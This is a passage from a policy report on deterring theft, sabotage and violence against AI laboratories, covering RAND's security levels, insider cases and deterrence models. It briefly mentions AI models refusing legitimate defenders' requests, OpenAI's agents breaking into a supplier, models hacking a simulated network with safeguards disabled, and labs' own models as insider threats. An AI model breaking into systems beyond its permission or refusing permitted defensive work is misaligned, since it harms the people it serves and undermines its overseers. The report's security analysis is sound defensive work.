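The rise shows that whatever had held these attackers back was not strong enough once attacking became easier. We can't tell from it how much attacks have increased overall, because neither agency gave a total and some hackers may have started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. It is also too early to say whether the attackers were right to think they could escape punishment, because prosecutions can take more than a year. An American who helped run LizardStresser, one of the booters, was arrested in October 2016 and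 sentenced in March 2018.

Police can disrupt some of the tools behind the rise more easily than others. An illegal reseller has to let customers find it and pay it, so the police can disrupt it much as they disrupted the booters. But they cannot take back an open model that someone has already downloaded.

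## Who attacks AI laboratories, and why

Booter operators and ransomware gangs want money, and so do some of the people who attack AI laboratories. Others want to copy a model, damage a laboratory's work or stop the development of AI. An attacker who wants money has to stay free to enjoy it, but someone who thinks AI will kill everyone may think it is well worth going to prison to prevent that.

Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training one. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Foreign governments and rival companies are best placed to use a stolen model, and both have a lot to lose. Instead of stealing a model, some companies imitate it by training their own on its outputs,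 which is called distillation. A criminal gang would be more likely to sell the weights or demand a ransom for not publishing them.

A saboteur might work for a government that wants to slow a rival, or be an employee with a grudge. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging the training of a model. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

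Some people with ideological aims want AI development to stop, while others think everyone should have the model weights and might leak them.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. It graded attackers by the resources they could put into a single operation and defined a matching level of security for each grade.

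| Grade | Typical attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | Hobbyists | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | Individual hackers, or gangs making a low-priority attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
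| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of the largest state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders are in the third grade with the best criminal gangs because they already have access that an outsider would have to work for. Most activists who oppose AI would be in the first grade, but they could move up to the third at once if one employee with the right access joined them.

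The grades do not measure how much an attacker has to lose. A laboratory knows its employees' names and addresses, and many employees own valuable shares in it. A threat that would stop an employee might have no effect on a gang in a country that won't extradite its members.

RAND's study also covers only the theft and copying of weights. Throwing a firebomb takes no computer skills, so an attacker too unskilled to steal a model could still kill someone. RAND measured attackers' resources in skilled people and months of work. AI agents can now do part of that work, so RAND's grades probably understate what some attackers can do.

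### Thieves, leakers and insiders

At least one leading AI model has leaked irreversibly, and RAND thinks a second leak arguably counts too. Both leaks it cites came through people the developer had trusted with a copy, and neither leaker seems to have wanted money. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers, and someone soon posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked an older model.

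Also in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI, and the threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent when victims don't report attacks.

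Attackers also target the laboratories' suppliers. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, copied the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI did not say who was responsible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another supplier to the industry.

Prosecutors have brought their most serious case against Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. He copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres for about a year before Google noticed. The U.S. Attorney's Office said in March 2024 that he had secretly worked for two technology companies based in China. A superseding indictment later increased the counts of stealing trade secrets from four to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Superseding Indictment Charges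 Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*). A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. He had a well-paid job and his freedom to lose, so *C* was large, but he may have thought he would not be caught.

OpenAI caught a suspected insider faster. On 30 September 2026, its staff found a listening device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). A hidden camera then recorded an engineer allegedly checking the device, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

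Investigators have not established whether the suspect, an engineer and Saudi citizen, had a sponsor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge released him on $1 million bail because there was too little evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his extensive contacts with Saudi officials give him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The hearing was due on 3 December.

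In most of these cases, the culprit or suspect is an individual rather than an organised group. Only the Ding case has led to a conviction for helping a foreign government. But public cases are unrepresentative, because the most skilled thieves are the least likely to appear in them.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Security guards stopped him, and nobody was hurt in either attack.

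According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police at the headquarters found Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" that carried his name. The document called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, included an admission of trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He had emailed a version to his former college the same day. The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) adds that he allegedly brought a knife, a gun and ammunition from Texas.

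The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. One federal charge carries up to 20 years and the other up to 10. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. PBS reported that his lawyer called the case a "property crime, at best". The lawyer later said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

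If the allegations are true, the attacker made almost no effort to stay anonymous. He ran from Altman's home, then went straight to the company's headquarters with a signed confession. He must have expected the police to identify him, and the possible sentence was already very long. He may have cared so much about stopping AI that prison hardly mattered to him, or he may have been too ill to weigh the consequences. A longer sentence would not have deterred him in either case, but persuasion might have worked in the first and medical treatment in the second.

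Punishment may have deterred other people despite this case, since those who decided against an attack do not appear in court records. Some such attackers are also harder to find. Theodore Kaczynski mailed bombs to computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives for 17 years before his brother recognised the ideas in his published manifesto.

Threats may work better on helpers, as Wilner argues. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call may have been innocent.

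### AI as a grievance

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Some terrorism researchers think the two attacks may mark the return of an old pattern. In England the Luddites broke textile machines from 1811, and in the 1990s the Earth Liberation Front set fire to property in the name of the environment. In such cases, people believed that a technology was doing serious harm and that they had no lawful way to object, and they could identify someone to blame.

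Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes three kinds of grievance. People may fear for their livelihoods, feel that technology is robbing their lives of meaning, or see it as a threat to humanity or nature. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had allegedly written about "our impending extinction", a grievance of the third kind.

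It can be hard to find someone to blame when AI causes harm. When an algorithm rejects a claim for benefits, the people who designed it may never have heard of the claimant. Researchers call this an accountability gap. They theorise that people who cannot find the person responsible turn their anger on people and things that represent AI, such as company executives, local politicians who approve data centres, or power substations. They also expect some attacks to come from insiders, including workers who have lost out to automation and AI researchers who feel guilty about their work.

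This theory rests on historical comparisons and a few recent cases, and its proponents do not claim to have tested it. The link between the accountability gap and violence is especially uncertain. If having someone to blame makes violence more likely, harm with no obvious culprit might leave people angry but peaceful. The attack on Altman's home is weak evidence for the gap, because someone who fears extinction can blame the leaders of AI companies. Altman signed a 2023 public statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

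The theory also doesn't explain why so few of the millions of people who worry about AI carry out attacks. A useful test would compare towns where residents objected to a data centre and lost with towns where they objected and won. If closed channels lead to violence, officials in the towns where residents lost should receive more threats.

### Reducing the motive for violence

Delegitimization can lower *G*, the gain an attacker expects. Imagine someone who believes that killing an executive would reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, they would see this as equivalent to saving eight million lives, which no prison sentence could outweigh. But if they became convinced that the killing would discredit everyone who wants stricter rules for AI, and that the company would appoint a replacement, *G* would be negative and they would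 have no reason to attack, even without the threat of punishment.

Other critics of AI are the best people to make this argument, because a potential attacker may already trust them. Sharif's criticism of al-Qaida drew attention for a similar reason. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack on Altman's home. Someone who hears the same critics say that AI could kill everyone might find such statements inconsistent. Critics therefore need to explain why violence would make the danger worse, as well as why it is wrong.

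A government should not turn this argument into a threat. It could follow Trager and Zagorcheva's suggestion to threaten a group's political cause by announcing that it would block new AI rules after any attack. But this would punish peaceful critics for attacks they could not control, and would give opponents of regulation a reason to stage an attack and blame it on the critics.

Early intervention against radicalization relies on friends, relatives and online moderators to notice when someone is moving towards violence. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and that it feared he might harm people at AI companies. The group expelled him and warned the police. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside.

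Stop AI's members knew the man, but screening strangers is much less accurate. Suppose 100,000 people post angry messages about AI and ten of them are planning violence. A method that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be planning violence. Offering help to someone flagged by mistake does little harm, but a police raid could create a grievance.

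Lawful outlets for grievances include protests, lawsuits, public hearings on data centres, and ways for employees to report concerns. These need to be able to affect decisions, since a hearing that never does may convince people that objecting is useless. Opening them before an attack is better than opening them just after one, when doing so could look like a reward for violence.

The main objection to all three proposals is that they work on people who can be persuaded but not on the most dangerous people. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with some sympathy for violence, 900 each have a 0.1% chance of attacking and the other 100 each have a 9% chance. The expected number of attacks is then 9.9, and persuading all 900 of the less dangerous people would reduce it only to 9.

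The objection is weaker if people become dangerous gradually, because persuasion could reach them before they become committed. People who have rejected violence can also refuse to help an attacker, or report one. But they may not get the chance if the attacker tells nobody, and a laboratory still needs guards and locked doors.

### Which approach could reach each attacker

The table gives a judgement for each type of attacker. Researchers have not tested most of these judgements on people who attack AI laboratories.

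| Attacker | Punishment | Denial | Delegitimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang abroad | Weak if its members are safe from arrest, though sanctions can reduce profits | Strong, because a failed theft earns nothing | Very weak |
| Employee who steals for money | Strong if the employee expects to be caught | Strong if few people can reach the weights | Weak |
| Employee who acts on conscience | Moderate, because some will accept the penalty | Moderate, because secrets can leave in a person's memory | Fairly strong, especially if managers act on concerns |
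| Rival company | Strong where courts can reach its business | Strong if copying costs more than it saves | Weak, apart from damage to its reputation |
| Foreign government | Moderate if the victim can identify it and is willing to respond | Weak against the most capable states | Very weak |
| Organised anti-AI group | Moderate against leaders, funders and helpers | Moderate, because a failed attack still brings publicity | Fairly strong if the group depends on public support |
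| Lone attacker who accepts prison or death | Very weak | Weak as a deterrent, but guards can stop the attack | Possible before the person becomes committed, weak afterwards |

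## Proposals to make attacks on AI laboratories fail or not pay

Denial works against anonymous attackers because it doesn't require identifying them. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of stealing a model worth 100 to them, and a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing 200. The expected gain of 30 exceeds the expected loss of 10, so the thief tries it. To deter the thief by punishment alone, the authorities would have to raise the chance of punishment above 15%, which is difficult if the thief hides well. The laboratory could instead deter the thief by cutting the chance of success below 10%.

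Denial also carries little risk of harming an innocent suspect, and it can stop attackers who don't fear punishment. But the laboratory has to maintain it constantly and against every possible attacker.

### Few copies and few people

An attacker needs only one copy of the weights, so the worst-protected copy largely determines the chance of success. RAND advises laboratories to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) said some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

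RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 63%. With 30 people it is about 3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A laboratory can restrict access and still let most researchers experiment on a model by giving them software that doesn't let them copy it.

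A leading model takes up terabytes, which helps the defender because copying it takes time. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in under five hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the copying would take 23 days, and security staff would have much longer to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure too, with some thinking it very useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, and others thinking it ineffective and very disruptive. The limit would not protect research secrets, since, as Thiergart points out, an important one may be a couple of lines of code.

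### Hardware that hides the weights

A laboratory can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls that computer can then copy them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read, so an intruder who took over the rest of the machine would find the weights only in encrypted form. The laboratory releases the key only after checking cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software will use it.

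RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In 2026 the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security. One recent attempt is the company OPAQUE's open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it did little to show how well the system would resist a real thief.

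A tamper-resistant weight module would go further by taking in questions and sending out answers, with no way to send out the weights themselves. Banks already keep encryption keys in comparable devices, which use the keys without releasing them. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the module eighth in importance. The module would not prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers. RAND suggests limiting how many questions one account can ask.

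### Vetting staff and testing defences

Government-supported background checks for laboratory staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness in Gekker and colleagues' list. Such checks work best on people who already have something to hide. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about three years after the company hired him, so a check at hiring would probably have missed him. RAND therefore recommends ongoing programmes to detect insider threats and, for the higher levels of security, occasional tests of employees' integrity. Thiergart wants laboratories to treat their own AI models as possible insider threats too, since the models work inside the same systems.

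Outside testing shows a laboratory which attacks would succeed. RAND recommends hiring an elite team, paying it well, showing it the design and code, and having it try to steal the model weights. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI using a commercial AI model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. RAND had assumed that a serious criminal operation would have ten professionals, although breaking into a company is much less than taking its weights.

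Specifications for high-quality testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose this. The scores came from a workshop of 14 experts and seven others who judged how hard each measure would be to carry out.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five grades of attacker. A layer is a separate defence that an attacker has to defeat.

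| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login | – |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Physical login keys, basic outside testing, fewer copies of the weights | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
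| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

The number of layers rises because capable attackers have more zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND cites prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one. If defeating each layer required a zero-day at the top price, four layers would cost an attacker $10 million, the whole budget of a standard state operation on RAND's scale. Eight layers would cost $20 million, only 2% of what RAND assumes for a top-priority operation. Additional software defences therefore can't be the main obstacle to an attacker with that budget, and SL5 relies on cutting the weights off from the outside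 world. Intelligence agencies also find flaws themselves and reuse them, so their real cost may be much lower.

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 could not be achieved with existing products and that some of the work could take about five years. It saw no feasible way to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but not on the top levels. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

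### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories don't publish their security levels. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most of the leading ones were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told it that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

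The complaint about the method is fair, but Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about itself. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no leading developer could stop them. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a laboratory that can't stop sophisticated insiders is plausibly a little short of SL3.

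The two estimates suggest that the leading laboratories made little progress in 18 months. The comparison is rough because different people made the estimates from different information. The laboratories may also have improved at the same rate as attackers. RAND chose its measures in 2024, and they will stop fewer attackers as AI gets better at finding flaws.

### How much security to aim for

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prioritize protecting laboratories against terrorists and disloyal employees (SL3 or SL4) over protecting them against superpowers (SL5). They regard SL5 as a daunting task that would greatly slow AI development in the United States, because many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries and many could not get a security clearance. Theft by a superpower would also add only one potential attacker, which other states can deter.

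Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who in 2025 wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. Part of the argument is that someone who steals a model can remove its safety training, but Thiergart worries mainly about sabotage. Once AI models do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a laboratory set back by a few weeks might never catch up. This would be true even if China had equally good models and no reason to steal any.

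Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, also want security to match the risk to the nation, and suggest starting with technical standards and a small trial of running models under advanced protection. The trial would show how much such protection costs, which neither side of the dispute can estimate with much confidence.

The argument from numbers leaves out another reason to worry about theft by states. If a government steals a model and secures it poorly, or shares it with a proxy, the model may reach the groups that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to exclude. This risk depends on the thief, since a government that went to great trouble to steal a model would have good reason to guard it.

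For now, the two sides want many of the same things. RAND advises laboratories to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, and the leading laboratories have not finished SL3. In practice, the two sides disagree about work that takes years, such as new hardware and redesigned data centres, because anyone who may want SL5 in 2030 has to start that work now.

### Threats of sabotage need reachable laboratories

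Hendrycks and colleagues have a further reason not to make SL5 the priority. They want the major powers to deter one another by threatening sabotage, which could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. This plan, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, works only if rivals' laboratories stay vulnerable to attack. If the United States made its laboratories immune to covert attack, China would be left with missiles. It might not dare to use them, or it might use them and start a war.

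A laboratory could try to prevent theft while remaining vulnerable to sabotage. For example, encryption stops a thief from using a copied model but doesn't protect the building's power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres to be open to outside observation, and to be far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. However, many measures against theft, such as isolated networks and strict control of suppliers, would also keep out covert saboteurs.

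A laboratory also can't leave a security hole that only a rival superpower can use, because a criminal gang or an opponent of AI might find it, especially with the help of AI agents. If one of them then wrecked a training run anonymously, the victim might blame the rival and retaliate.

The length of the delay that sabotage would cause heavily affects whether mutual vulnerability makes the powers cautious. The threat would deter little if a laboratory could recover in two weeks. A threat of permanent damage would be frightening, but it would also tempt each side to strike first. The arrangement needs a delay between these extremes, and it is hard to see how two rivals could be sure that sabotage would cause one while AI is changing the speed of research.

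### Making a successful attack worth less

The measures so far reduce *s*, the chance of success. Others reduce *G*, the gain if the attack succeeds.

**Chips.** A stolen model is useless without computers to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose recording who owns advanced AI chips, inspecting data centres, punishing smugglers more heavily and adding features that reveal a chip's location. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

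Chip controls work best against thieves who need a lot of chips. Suppose each copy of a stolen model needs eight chips. A government that wants 10,000 copies doing research at once needs 80,000, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing. A gang that wants one copy to plan break-ins needs only eight, which it could buy second-hand or rent under a false name. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep dangerous AI from small groups, but chip controls are less effective against them. The controls would still limit how many attacks such a group could run at once.

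**Backups.** A saboteur gains less if the laboratory recovers quickly. If deleting a model would delay a laboratory by 60 days without a backup and three days with one, the backup removes 95% of the delay. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal. The laboratory can encrypt it and divide the key among several people, so that no one person can decrypt it alone. The laboratory also needs backups from different dates, because a saboteur's changes to a model may go unnoticed until the most recent backups are corrupt too.

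Very high security can make recovery harder. At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to retrieve a lost encryption key, since a thief could exploit one. But a saboteur who destroyed the key would then make the encrypted weights permanently unusable. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about theft or destruction.

**Early access for defenders.** A thief may steal a model to find flaws in other people's software. If defenders use the same model first and fix those flaws, the stolen copy is worth less. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI also wants its models to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In August 2026 it offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders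 had complained that AI models refused their requests, which happened to Hugging Face in July while it was investigating a break-in to its own systems.

Rosen and Covino think early access gives defenders an advantage only if the government also passes on information about flaws quickly enough for people to fix them. The AI-assisted attackers of autumn 2026 were still using familiar weaknesses, despite the record rate of repairs. According to Martin, Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A company has to keep its own network running, while an attacker may not care if an AI agent crashes the victim's network. Early access also does nothing to stop a thief who wants the model for research.

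### Whether hardening deters attackers or moves them

No study has measured how attackers respond when an AI laboratory improves its security. The best-known evidence on similar questions comes from airports. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers, mostly with metal detectors, and other countries followed. The economists Walter Enders, Todd Sandler and Jon Cauley used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 to compare hijackings before and after screening began.

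| Type of hijacking | Average per quarter before 1973 | Estimated long-run fall per quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within the United States | 6.7 | 5.6 (84%) |
| Transnational terrorist | 3.0 | 1.8 (59%) |
| All others | 6.8 | 5.1 (75%) |

Hijackings clearly became rarer, but metal detectors may not be the only reason. Many people who hijacked American planes wanted to go to Cuba, and in February 1973 Cuba agreed to return or prosecute them. Hijackers therefore became more likely to be punished at the same time as their chances of success fell.

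In a 1993 study, Enders and Sandler examined other kinds of terrorist attack over the same period. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but took more hostages by other means, such as kidnapping. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassies fell and assassinations rose. Hijackings within the United States fell the most, perhaps because hijackers who wanted a free flight to Cuba, unlike terrorists who wanted hostages, had no other way to get one.

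When one AI laboratory becomes harder to attack, a thief's closest substitute is often another laboratory. Suppose a thief values one company's model at 100 and has a 20% chance of stealing it, for an expected gain of 20. A competitor's model is worth 80 to the thief, who has a 15% chance of stealing it, for an expected gain of 12. Each attempt also takes effort and risk equivalent to a loss of 10. If the first company cuts the thief's chance to 5%, the expected gain from attacking it falls to 5, and the thief turns to the competitor, which is still worth attacking. The thief has no worthwhile target until the competitor also cuts the chance to 5%, which lowers the expected gain there to 4.

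In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat laboratory security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company that improves its security alone pays the whole cost and may divert thieves to another laboratory, which is a strong argument for common minimum standards.

Some displacement is welcome, as when a thief gives up and downloads an open-weight model, which is less capable but requires no break-in. Other kinds are worse, because a spy who can't get through the network may bribe or threaten an employee, and someone who can't get into an office may go to an executive's home. RAND's SL5 includes personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, but the attacks of April 2026 suggest that executives need it well before their companies reach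 that level.

Attackers looking for any easy victim should be the quickest to move on to another target. The NCSC describes attackers using familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many are looking for easy victims, and basic precautions should still work against them. A government that wants one particular model has fewer alternatives and will probably keep trying.

### The cost to research speed

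RAND warns that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Researchers would have to work through restricted interfaces, wait for reviews and do without some of their usual software. Thiergart, who wants SL5, thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would be prohibitively expensive, that clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. A company might not even be able to keep serving customers with a model protected at SL5.

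Security that slows research can be worthwhile even if research speed is all that matters. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a security measure slows a laboratory's research by 10%, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the measure is worthwhile when it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points. A measure that slowed research by half would lose the laboratory six months a year, and would have to cut the chance by at least 75 points.

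That calculation counts only the laboratory's lead. If a criminal used the stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people other than the laboratory's shareholders, so companies left to decide for themselves will tend to buy too little security. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. Thiergart instead suggests rewarding companies that reach a certain level of security, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Not everyone would see slower research as a loss, since some people think AI is advancing too fast.

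### An AI breaks into a hardened network

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network, which makes denial look much harder. The institute uses such networks to test how well AI models can break in. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It built the network with a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

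Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired tools, rather than only running existing hacking software. An amateur on RAND's scale has $1,000, enough for five typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

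An amateur could not simply repeat the test, however, because the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network during the attacks and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Fifteen hours might be long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and shut it out. All the runs were against the same network, so twelve successes in twelve attempts are weak evidence of how the model would do against a different one.

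Even with these conditions, the result weakens the case for relying on layers of ordinary software. The earlier estimate of $10 million to defeat four layers depended on flaws being scarce and expensive, and a model that can find new ones cheaply would greatly reduce that figure. Hardware limits depend less on flawless software. A thief who takes over every computer in the office still can't copy two terabytes in an afternoon if the only cable carries one megabyte per second.

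The result also makes the laboratories' model weights more valuable to attackers. They can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but if they stole its weights, they could remove the safeguards and use the model to break into other laboratories.

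## Proposals to punish or disrupt those who attack AI laboratories

An attacker who can look for new software flaws for a few hundred dollars can afford to fail many times. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a Microsoft-funded report from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that the main weakness of relying on defence alone is that attackers lose little when they fail. An army that attacks a fortified position loses soldiers and is weaker the next time, whereas a hacker who fails may learn something about the target's defences.

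Punishment makes defence more valuable because attackers can no longer keep trying indefinitely. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to steal a model, with a 5% chance of success each time. If failure carries no penalty, the thief will eventually succeed, and better security only delays this. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of ending in arrest, the thief has a 71% chance of succeeding before being caught. The laboratory can lower this to 20% by cutting the chance of success to 0.5% per attempt.

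Louise Marie Hurel and Gareth Mott of RUSI, a British defence research institute, also want governments to go beyond denial. According to Siebens and Pytlak's summary of their 2025 paper, governments can threaten to answer a cyberattack with something other than a cyberattack. Hurel and Mott suggest ranking possible responses from mild to severe, and judging how bad an attack is by comparing it with other disruptions, such as natural disasters. That comparison suits sabotage better than theft, because stealing a copy of a laboratory's model weights may not interrupt its work.

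### A national AI deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues recommend a national AI deterrence strategy consisting of two documents. The first would be a detailed, largely classified plan for officials, with responses graded according to whether the attackers stole model weights, sabotaged infrastructure, attacked suppliers or coerced staff. The second would be a declaratory policy, a short and deliberately less detailed public statement of how the government would respond.

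Gekker and colleagues argue that foreign governments may currently expect no consequences for attacking AI laboratories, because the laboratories are private companies and the United States has never said what it would do if someone stole from or sabotaged one. It might still respond forcefully after a serious attack, and would then run all the risks of escalation without having deterred the attack. A deterrence strategy would need no new technology. Outside researchers could work out which responses are proportionate and which legal powers already exist, but only senior officials could get the departments involved to agree, and no office currently has that job.

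They accept that the public statement is hard to get right, because a rigid promise could force the government into a response that does not suit the case, while a vague one may not deter anyone. They prefer some ambiguity, but Siebens and Pytlak think adversaries will test it until they provoke a response.

Both views can be right at different times, because a secret threshold for punishment can deter more than a public one until someone tests it. Suppose a government will punish only thefts above a certain value, which it keeps secret. An attacker thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and punishment would cost the attacker 150. A theft worth 30 then has a 30% chance of punishment and an expected cost of 45, so it isn't worthwhile, nor is a theft of any other size. If the government had announced a threshold of 50, the attacker would have taken 49. But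 once somebody steals 20 and goes unpunished, everyone knows that the threshold is higher than 20. A theft worth 30 now has only a 12.5% chance of punishment and an expected cost of about 19, so the attacker goes ahead.

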